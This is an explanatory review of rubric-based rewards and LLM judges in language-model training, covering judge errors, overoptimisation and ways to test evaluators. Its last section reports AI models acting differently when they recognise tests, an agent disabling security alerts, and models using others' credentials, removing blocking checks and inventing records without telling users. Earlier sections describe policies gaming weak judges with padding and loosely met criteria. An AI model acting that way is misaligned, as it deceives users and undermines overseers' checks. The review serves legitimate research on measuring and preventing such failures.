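### The case for rubrics

Anyone can read a rubric, so a doctor can object to a criterion before training starts, and a developer who notices something odd in the policy's answers can look up which criteria rewarded it. A reward model has no such list, so OpenAI had to search its training data to find which reward favoured goblins.

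Rubrics can also be used for questions whose answers no program can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that checking an answer against a key is a special case of rubric grading, with only one criterion. Even when a key exists, it can't be used to check the reasoning behind an answer. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which models trained with both answer keys and rubrics did better than models trained with either alone.

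Gunjal and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by doctors, the best version achieved a relative gain of up to 31 per cent over a model whose judge had given each answer a single mark from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was 7 per cent.

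A smaller experiment compared sources of rubrics, using some HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| What the training judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
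| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by a model that was given a reference answer did about as well as rubrics written by people, which matters because expert time is expensive. In each of the last three rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10. In the main experiments, this worked better than the weighted fraction, which Gunjal and colleagues found easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

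Part of the HealthBench gain in the main experiments may come from answers that suit the judge, because the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, graded answers in both training and the test. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but mostly free of this problem.

### Why errors about the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked which of an evaluator's mistakes do the most harm in training. Suppose the developer trains with a KL penalty of weight β, which holds the policy near its starting point. The best possible policy under this penalty then has a simple form:

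new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 1 gains 148 times as much probability as one that scores 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on the highest scores, and mistakes among low-scoring answers have little effect.

To see the size of the effect, let an answer's quality be its true rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. One evaluator ranks everything correctly, another reverses the order of the best 40 per cent, and another reverses the order of the worst 40 per cent. The formula gives these average qualities after training:

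| β | All correct | Best 40% reversed | Worst 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

An evaluator that reverses the ranking of the best answers produces the familiar rise and fall in quality during training, while the effect of reversing the same number of the worst answers soon fades. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that an evaluator that ranks only the top 10 per cent of answers correctly comes close to the ideal after moderate training.

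One premise of the argument is that answers of equal quality get equal scores, so it doesn't cover shortcuts such as length, which give equally good answers different scores. Still, the weakness it describes in rubrics is real, because two strong answers often meet the same criteria and tie.

The remedy in *Chasing the Tail* is to show a language model two excellent answers and have it write criteria that distinguish them. In one medical case, two answers tied until the model added a criterion that only one of them met, which was to mention that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The process then repeats with the two answers that score highest under the new rubric.

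Zhang and colleagues used such rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model and compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. On health questions, the trained model won 21.7 per cent of the comparisons with the original rubrics. It won 22.4 per cent after one round of refining the rubrics with good answers, 26.5 per cent after one round with excellent answers, and 34.4 per cent after four rounds with varied, excellent answers. In longer runs, the refined rubrics also delayed the decline in quality.

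GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the comparisons partly measure how well the rubrics captured its own preferences. Scores on HealthBench, whose criteria come from doctors, rose less, from 0.300 to 0.351. Even the refined rubrics ranked GPT-4.1's preferred answer higher in only 47.9 per cent of pairs from the stronger model, up from 40.3 per cent, with ties counted as failures.

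### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

A rubric score can mislead because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria omit something. A later study separates these causes, with contributions from several researchers at Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and on science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as reference judges and were not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria and 75.8 per cent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with them on 92.1 per cent in both subjects.

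Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three reference judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score kept climbing while the reference score levelled off, and by the end of training most of the policy's apparent progress was false. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same increase on medical questions, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

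The rise in errors during training is better evidence than their level. A judge that makes random mistakes will sometimes reject a criterion at one check and wrongly accept it at the next, even if the quality of the answers hasn't changed. Some of the strong judge's errors may be of this kind, but random mistakes would not become more common as training went on.

HealthBench scores support this reading. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, its score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

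The two training judges scored much closer together in a test on ordinary answers. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with human experts, the weak judge scored 76.3 for medicine and 74.5 for science, and the strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1. A developer who saw only these scores might reasonably have chosen the weak judge, which was cheaper.

A language model sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types:

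| Type of error | Share | An example for the patient's question |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires both the blood-pressure and the kidney risk, and the answer gives one |
| Something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | The answer says to "be careful", and the judge infers a warning about kidneys |
| A related point counts as the exact one | 29.4% | The answer discusses side effects in general, and the criterion names a particular one |

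Under the judges' instructions, a criterion with several parts is met only if every part is met. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error hardly differed between judges or during training. The policy seems to have caused more errors of the same kinds rather than new ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a better judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how probable those answers were under the same policy with and without the rubric. A small difference means that the policy already writes as if it could see the rubric. In every run, this measure correlated with the reference score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the measure stopped improving midway through training, though nothing in the training score indicated that training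 should stop.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

A strong judge fixed most of the grading errors, but the answers may still have become worse. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy that the strong judge had trained and compared it with the original model on 500 questions. When the three reference judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions. When they judged the answers without rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. They also gave these average marks from 1 to 7:

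| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is probably because of what the rubrics covered. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 per cent of the total weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and longer answers made more claims, more of which were wrong.

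This pattern matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that a system sacrifices whatever its score omits. The researchers describe their own evidence as correlational because they did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

The judges without rubrics were not neutral either, because their instructions told them to attend especially to factual errors and to rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. That must account for some of their preference for the original model. By contrast, the same training run raised the model's HealthBench score by almost half, but HealthBench also gives most of its weight to including things. No doctor or patient compared the two models' answers. Still, the fall in factual correctness is hard to dismiss, because each of the three judges found it separately.

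### Omitting criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found overoptimisation on questions held out from training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it every 20 steps on the hardest part of HealthBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as the training judge, provided the reference score. This score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then, every science answer reached the maximum length, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

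To address this, Yang and colleagues leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step. The omitted criteria are the same for all answers to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable, and tests always use the full rubric. Each criterion keeps the same relative influence on average, but one answer's lead over another becomes unreliable if it rests on a single criterion. If each criterion has an even chance of omission, such a lead disappears in half the steps, while a lead spread over six criteria disappears completely in about one step in 64. They offer this as an intuition rather than a proven mechanism.

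| Share of criteria omitted | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Randomly omitting criteria reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were omitted, compared with 21.5 points when none were. Omitting about 60 per cent of the medical criteria gave 27.7 per cent, slightly worse than omitting none, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover the whole quality.

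Nearly all these figures come from single training runs. The exception is a 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained twice on medical questions with half the criteria omitted. It averaged 26.2 per cent in one run and 23.1 in the other, while the run with the full rubric averaged 23.2. Chance alone can therefore produce a difference of 3 points, which is enough to explain all the medical gains. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

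### Writing and revising criteria

These experiments support several practical rules, though some much better than others.

A criterion that nearly every answer meets provides almost no training signal. If all 16 answers to a prompt meet it, it adds the same amount to each score, and comparing the scores with their average cancels that amount. Zhang and colleagues suggest, in their instructions to the model that writes the rubrics, that an answer should fail about half the criteria. Their gains from comparing excellent answers are the best evidence for avoiding criteria that nearly every answer meets. This rule applies more to criteria that reward merits than to those that penalize faults. A criterion that penalizes advice to skip prescribed medicine does little harm while no answer gives that advice, and it will be needed if one does.

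Developers should be wary of criteria that an answer can meet by its form alone. Yang and colleagues give a rubric for a question about the age at which children get "nursemaid's elbow", a partly dislocated elbow. One criterion requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A policy can learn to supply headings and phrases without learning any medicine. In the experiment with the strong judge, the share of safety-disclaimer criteria that answers met rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, the largest increase for any type of criterion, while the judges' marks for safety fell slightly.

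Vague criteria are a problem because a judge can read them generously. Gunjal and colleagues tried using one generic list for all prompts, with items such as "response is concise", and the resulting policy was worse than one trained with rubrics written for each question. It is better for a criterion to state the fact the response should contain. For example, "says that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is better than "mentions the capital of Canada", which leaves the judge to decide whether to accept Toronto.

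Each criterion should also contain only one requirement. In the study of weak and strong judges, the most common error, at 32.9 per cent, was to give credit for meeting only half of a two-part criterion. Nobody in that study retrained a policy with the criteria split, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Checking each criterion separately can miss how the parts of an answer fit together. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a mark for the whole answer, along with code checks for explicit constraints such as a word limit. With this combination, one judge's average score on a standard test of ranking answers rose from 66.3 to 78.1. A mark for the whole answer can bring back the biases that rubrics are supposed to avoid, but it could also catch padded answers that score well against a list of facts.

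Duplicate criteria give a requirement more weight than anyone intended. The 16 criteria in the elbow rubric fall into five groups, and the criteria within each group largely repeat one another. An example rubric from *Rubrics as Rewards*, about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic, gives 5 points for applying the dosage formula and 3 more for showing the same calculation. Yang and colleagues tested a version of their method that omits similar criteria together. If two criteria express the same requirement and each is independently omitted half the time, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Omitting them as a pair removes the requirement half the time. The grouped version did better in all six comparisons they report, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But for the one model they trained twice, the earlier pair of runs favoured the ungrouped version by 1.1 points, so the evidence against duplicates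 is suggestive at best.

The patient's question shows why rubrics need criteria for faults, but writing these in advance may achieve little. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy with fault criteria written by a language model and one without, and both policies scored 37.2 per cent. They suspect that language models struggle to predict which mistakes a policy will make. Collecting faults from actual answers seems more promising.

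In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) automatically test whether a rubric can be exploited before training on it. They have one model write an answer that scores as high as possible while being as useless as possible, and then an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the useless one by at least 0.20, they count the rubric as exploitable. Nearly 99 per cent of the model-written rubrics failed this rather strict test. Among 12,147 exploits, a third contained wrong content that no criterion penalised, and another third relied on a loose reading of a criterion.

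A repair step then proposes new criteria and keeps those that score the honest answer above the useless one. About four-fifths of the criteria it kept rewarded specific content, such as naming the missing examination findings, and the rest penalised faults. Criteria that require specific content can evidently identify an empty answer as well as penalties can.

The full system scored higher on a professional version of HealthBench than training on unrepaired rubrics did, by 10.9 points with a 9-billion-parameter model and 12.4 points with a 27-billion-parameter model. But the full system also revised its training questions as the policy improved, which may account for most of the gain. Adding the search for exploits to a system that already revised its questions and rubrics raised the score by 2.7 points.

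Criteria that reward merits need revision during training, as do those that penalise faults. The criterion about paracetamol, for example, becomes useless once every answer suggests it. Yang and colleagues tried a method that automatically shifts weight towards the criteria that currently separate the answers. Its late reference score was 27.0 per cent, compared with 28.2 for fixed weights. The difference is small enough that it could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that the criteria on which answers differ most may be the ones the policy is just learning to exploit. A developer can tell whether this is happening only by reading some of the answers.

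## Testing whether an evaluator measures the quality

Reading the policy's answers takes time and happens after the developer has paid for the training. A team can catch many faults earlier by testing the evaluator itself. These tests range from an afternoon's work to a full training run, so it makes sense to start with the quickest. This order also makes the results easier to interpret, because an evaluator that gives random verdicts will fail most of the later tests, and it will be hard to tell why from those failures alone.

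| Test | Sign of failure | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same judgement | Verdicts change between runs or when the instructions are reworded | Clarify the instructions or average several runs |
| Compare with experts | Errors cluster on a few criteria or in one direction | Rewrite those criteria or give them to people |
| Make edits that leave the quality unchanged | Verdicts change | Find the shortcut and correct for it |
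| Make small edits that change the quality | Verdicts stay the same | Name the missed fault in the rubric or change the judge |
| Vary one dimension at a time | Scores for other dimensions move too | Collect examples that separate them or merge the scores |
| Choose answers and train briefly | The chosen answers or the trained policy are no better | Compare scores within each question and try another evaluator |
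| Grade the trained policy's answers | The evaluator's scores rise while the experts' marks don't | Stop, label new answers and retrain the evaluator |

### Repeatability

A team can begin by having the judge score the same answer several times. If an answer to the tenant gets 8 out of 10 once and 5 the next time, a one-point lead over another answer means little. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If developers switch this off, the judge will give nearly identical scores each time, but those scores may be just as arbitrary as before. A more demanding test is to reword the judge's instructions, or swap the order of two answers, and count how many verdicts change.

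Some evaluators have instead borrowed reliability statistics from educational testing, which need only one round of marking and don't require knowing the correct verdicts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. One such statistic, KR-20, is high when answers that meet one criterion also tend to meet the others. Zhu had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists, and knew the correct verdicts from having built the answers point by point. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Reading 0.52 as the judge's reliability would therefore be a mistake, because a perfect judge would have scored about the same.

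The formula shows why. In its standardised form, with K criteria and an average correlation r between them,

KR-20 = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

With ten criteria and the correlation of 0.098 in Zhu's correct verdicts, this gives a KR-20 of 0.52. The correlation depends mainly on how much the answers differ in overall quality. When Zhu simulated a judge that was wrong 4.72 per cent of the time and changed only the answers, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A low KR-20 may therefore mean only that the team tested the judge on answers of similar overall quality.

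In Zhu's experiment, the judge's reply was not in a usable form for 30 of the 210 answers, and all 30 were answers to the same three questions. A team that drops such cases without saying so is no longer testing its judge on the full set of questions it chose.

### Agreement with experts

The next step is to compare the evaluator's verdicts with those of people who know the subject. The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. In Zhu's experiment, the judge was wrong on 4.7 per cent of its verdicts overall, but it gave credit for 10.4 per cent of the points that answers lacked and missed only 0.1 per cent of the points they contained. A policy trained against this judge could earn rewards for points it had left out. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so the team could start by rewriting those five.

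A single agreement score can also hide weak agreement on individual dimensions. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The models' estimates of overall quality correlated at 0.37 with those of eight human raters. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the three expert raters and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters.

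The researchers then measured how far ratings were from what the summary's quality, the dimension and each rater's strictness would predict. They called a case hard if this distance was above the median for its group, people or models. On factual consistency, 74.7 per cent of cases were hard for the models and 50.8 per cent for people. On coherence, 34.8 per cent were hard for the models and 57.3 per cent for people. A team that looked only at the overall correlation would miss that its judges were least predictable on factual consistency. The largest of these judges had 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for much larger ones.

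A second judge is a poor substitute for the experts because two judges can share the same errors. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human labels 73.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5 matched them 70.2 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the two models would have agreed with each other in about 60 per cent of cases, but they agreed in 89 per cent. This implies that both contradicted the human label in about 22 per cent of cases. Some of those labels may be wrong, since human raters agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time, but the second judge still adds little independent evidence.

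### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

A judge can agree with experts on ordinary answers by relying on shortcuts. Edits provide a stricter test because the team controls what changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that researchers have thoroughly tested whether judges ignore irrelevant changes, but have hardly tested whether they notice relevant ones. They define two measures:

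S (invariance) = probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the quality unchanged

R (sensitivity) = probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the quality

An ideal judge has S = 1 and R = 1. A judge that calls every answer "good" never changes its verdict, so it has S = 1 and R = 0. It would pass every test for bias towards length or formatting. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, yet each has an average of 0.5. A high value of one measure also does not guarantee a high value of the other, so a team needs to report both.

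Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific statement claims more than its evidence supports. Suppose a study supports the sentence "Ibuprofen may raise blood pressure in some patients." Changing "some" to "all" widens the claim's scope, and deleting "may" makes it stronger. Either edit turns the sentence into an overclaim, while a change of formatting does not.

One language model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked them. Three people who didn't know which version was the original then judged whether one sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. At least two of them found an overclaim in 246 of the 288 edits meant to create one. These human judgments keep the experiment from merely comparing one language model's assessments with another's.

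The researchers tested seven judge models from different companies across four domains. A judge whose verdicts change easily would look sensitive, so they collected numerical grades and chose a cut-off that kept S at 0.90 or above. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the judges gave stable grades after nearly all the harmless edits but missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered.

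| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring domain | Yes | 44.5% |
| Removal of a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general property | Yes | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Added intensifier, such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Removal of a hedge, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
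| Clauses in a different order | No | 8.4% |
| More or less formal wording | No | 5.3% |
| Different formatting | No | 2.9% |

The judges noticed wider claims more often than stronger ones (38.3 against 26.2 per cent). All seven judges differed in this direction, though for one the difference was practically zero. The weakness with hedges is worrying for training because reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, and if a policy deleted "may" from its sentences, the average judge would miss the change about four times in five.

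Llama 4 Scout tied for the highest invariance (S = 0.979), and its agreement with its own earlier grades on regrading was 0.97, but its sensitivity was the lowest of the seven judges, at 0.093. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, 0.561, but its agreement with its own earlier grades was only 0.41. It used a finer scale than most of the others, which makes exact repetition harder, and it still kept 91.7 per cent of its verdicts after harmless edits, so random changes cannot explain most of its sensitivity. A team choosing between these two judges on stability alone would have picked Llama 4 Scout.

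These figures concern overclaiming in scientific statements, and judges may be more or less sensitive to rudeness or bad legal advice. Most of the seven judges are small, cheap models, and stronger ones might do better. The harmless edits also didn't include changes in length. Chen and colleagues had planned to include padding and elaboration, but the annotators disagreed too often about whether those edits changed the claim. They also write in the abstract that prompting a model for accuracy moves the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite directions, but in the body of the paper they write that nobody has measured this yet.

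The method is easy to copy. The company could take 50 good answers to tenants and change a 14-day deadline to 40 days, or delete the words that restrict a rule to one country. Housing lawyers would then confirm that each change makes the answer worse. If the judge detects 16 of the 50 changes, R is 0.32, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.21 to 0.46. This estimate is rough, but good enough to distinguish a sensitive judge from an insensitive one.

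### Labels that surface features can predict

Many teams test their evaluators on public sets of labelled answers, which costs less than hiring lawyers. This works only if an evaluator has to recognise the quality to get the labels right. Labels leak when a superficial feature predicts them. For instance, if one model wrote all the good answers and another wrote all the bad ones, an evaluator could get full marks by recognising the first model's style.

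Chen and colleagues checked whether surface features reveal the labels in five public datasets. They trained simple predictors that could read only features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short character sequences. Four of the datasets contain pairs of answers, one marked as preferred, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The predictors picked the preferred answer in 54.7 per cent of cases for RM-Bench, 62.4 per cent for both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4 per cent for MT-Bench. For a dataset of their own, whose labels depended on how each answer was produced, the figure was 99.6 per cent.

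RewardBench overcorrected for evaluators' known preference for long answers. It aimed to make the preferred answer no longer than the rejected one, and in the released set the preferred answer is longer in only 40.3 per cent of pairs. An evaluator that always picks the shorter answer is therefore right 59.7 per cent of the time. RM-Bench handled this better by including every answer in three styles, so that style could not identify the correct one.

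A team can use the surface predictor as a baseline. What matters is the room left above it:

room for a real judge = people's agreement with the labels − surface predictor's agreement

Suppose, for example, that people agreed with MT-Bench's labels 80 per cent of the time. That would be 12.6 points better than a program that uses only surface features, and a judge would have to show its understanding within that gap. A judge that agreed with 70 per cent of the labels would beat the program by less than 3 points. Surface features can be relevant, however. MT-Bench's labels are people's votes, and the voters may have liked longer answers. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether the labels are faulty or accurately record a taste for length.

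### Separating the dimensions

Some evaluators score each dimension separately, which should make them easier to inspect, but only if each score measures the dimension it is named after. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 labelled components, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network weights each component according to the question, so that safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in an arithmetic problem.

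The researchers found that most of the components were highly correlated with verbosity, so a developer who put more weight on one of them would also be rewarding length. They therefore subtract enough of the verbosity score from each component to remove the correlation on a reference dataset. As with the length corrections Lamparth and colleagues examined, this doesn't guarantee that the correlation will also be removed on a trained policy's answers.

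In ArmoRM's model card, Wang and colleagues work through one example in which a user asks for synonyms of "beautiful". Five of the components predict human ratings of the answer on a scale from 0 to 4, and they came fairly close:

| Component | Human rating | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.8 |
| Correctness | 3 | 2.9 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.5 |
| Complexity | 2 | 1.4 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 1.3 |

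But the component with the largest weight in the final score was "code-complexity", although the question had nothing to do with code. This need not be a mistake, because the developers trained the second network to predict which answer people prefer, and nothing in that training required it to use the components according to their names. "Code-complexity" may capture something useful about ordinary prose. So someone who reads the weights as an explanation of the score could be badly misled.

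ArmoRM's combined score still performs well, at 89.0 on RewardBench compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model its developers built it from. Testing the combined score cannot show whether the components are separate, because the weights can compensate for overlap.

Correlations between components don't show whether each one measures its own quality either. Correct answers are usually more helpful, so accurate scores for the two would rise and fall together. The team needs pairs of answers that differ in only one dimension. For example, it could change only the deadline in an answer to the tenant to a wrong one, which should lower the correctness score and leave the verbosity score unchanged. Padding the answer with repetition should raise the verbosity score and leave the correctness score unchanged. Each edit tests the sensitivity of one component and the invariance of the other 18.

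If the helpfulness score falls when an answer gives the wrong deadline, the developer has to decide whether the drop is an error, since wrong advice is less helpful. Some dimensions overlap by definition, and reporting one score for those may be more honest than reporting two. For the rest, the developer can collect training examples in which the dimensions diverge, such as answers that are long and wrong or short and right.

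### Choosing answers and training policies

An evaluator that passes all these tests may still be poor at the job it is for, which is to pick out the better answers to a given question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) explains that overall agreement mixes two abilities. One is knowing which questions tend to get good answers, and the other is knowing which answer to a question is best. Only the second helps with selection. Suppose the judge scores three answers to an easy question and three to a hard one:

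| | True quality | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Hard question | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |

The judge gives its highest score to the worst answer both times, even though the correlation between score and quality across all six answers is high, at 0.81. It is better to measure how often the judge's first choice is the best answer, and how much of the possible improvement its choices achieve.

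Using an evaluator to train a model is a further test, and the best evidence on it is somewhat old. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine popular reward models to train a copy of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the results. The best of the nine trained models was rated 1,216, against 1,178 for the original model, which means people should prefer the trained model about 55 per cent of the time. Four of the nine were rated slightly lower than the original, but chance could explain the differences.

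The researchers compared these ratings with many ways of scoring the reward models beforehand. Accuracy at predicting people's choices between pairs of answers was the most useful, with a correlation of up to 0.80 with the final ratings. The correlation was higher for a reward model's scores in its weaker categories, such as mathematics or difficult prompts, than for its average score. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit any weak area. A reward model's success at ranking whole language models was almost unrelated to the final ratings, and scores on RewardBench were negatively correlated with them.

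The study's main correlation, 0.77, is based on only nine reward models, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared so many measures that some would look good by chance. They trained one small model with a method that learns from a fixed set of pairs, which leaves less opportunity for overoptimisation than reinforcement learning does. The negative result for RewardBench is a reason not to choose among the top few leaderboard entries by score, but it doesn't show that a bad score is harmless.

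There is also a theoretical reason why accuracy is not enough. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them perfectly. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three answers:

| | Quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
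| Answer 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Answer 3 | 2 | 0.02 | 1 |

Reward model A orders all three pairs correctly, and B gets one of them wrong. With the same step size, however, quality at first rises 50 times as fast with B, because B's scores are much further apart. B eventually leads the policy to answer 2, while A would lead it to the better answer 3 given enough time, so the choice between them depends on the length of the run.

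A reward model may give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's, so *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* concludes that different starting policies need different reward models. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't show which one suits the team's policy. The team can find out some of this with little compute by having its policy write several answers to each question and checking how far apart the scores are. It would learn more from a short training run with each of the two or three best candidates.

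### Answers from the trained policy

These results all describe the evaluator on a particular set of answers. Chen and colleagues point out that S and R depend on the judge, answers and edits together, so a judge that is sensitive on today's answers may not be on next month's. The team therefore has to repeat the main tests as training changes the policy.

A team can get an early warning about an evaluator without doing any training. The current policy writes many answers to each question, and the team checks whether the evaluator's choice keeps improving as it gets more answers to choose from. Frick and colleagues did this with up to 32 answers per question, using tasks that code can check. On a set of programming problems, many reward models chose worse answers when they had more to choose from, presumably because a larger set was more likely to contain a wrong program that they overrated.

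When the housing lawyers check new answers during training, the company could mix in old ones without saying which are which, so that the lawyers apply the same standard to both. The lawyers should read whole answers as well as check the rubric, because the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong judge met more criteria but gave worse answers. The team should also make new edits to the new answers. For example, if the policy has stopped using hedges, a test that removes hedges from its old answers no longer covers its most likely fault.

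### Fixed tests, real use and adversarial search

Developers have the same problem measuring alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as they intend. Nobody can test a model in every possible situation, so OpenAI says it relies on three kinds of proxies, each of which misses different things.

Fixed tests give every model the same tasks, such as one in which an agent meets an explicit refusal and could try to get around it. This makes it easy to compare models and to notice when a known fault returns. But the tests cover only faults that somebody has thought of, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had expected recognising a test to make models behave better in tests than in real use. Models with better test results still tended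 to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately measure how often models misbehave in real use.

Observing models during real work covers situations that no test designer imagined. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too. However, models are hard to compare this way because users and tasks change, and monitoring software can miss bad behaviour. OpenAI partly addresses the comparison problem by removing personal details from past conversations and having different models continue them from the same point. When testing agents, another language model imitates the replies of the software they use, but an unconvincing imitation can again reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

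OpenAI gives auditor agents a large computing budget to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, because some failures are too rare to turn up in ordinary use or too serious to wait for. An auditor changes the task, watches the model's response and adapts its next attempt. These searches have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. An adversarial search can prove that a failure is possible, but it gives little idea of how often it happens, because the auditor chose the conditions to provoke it.

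OpenAI is describing its own methods, mostly through examples, so outsiders can't judge from its account how much the three together still miss. But they feed into each other sensibly. When an auditor finds a new fault and OpenAI confirms it, OpenAI turns it into a fixed test for later models. The company with the tenants could do the same on a small scale by adding to its judge's test set every bad answer that its lawyers or an adversarial model found. It would also have to keep replacing old cases, because OpenAI finds that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

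## A worked case: training a model to write good prose

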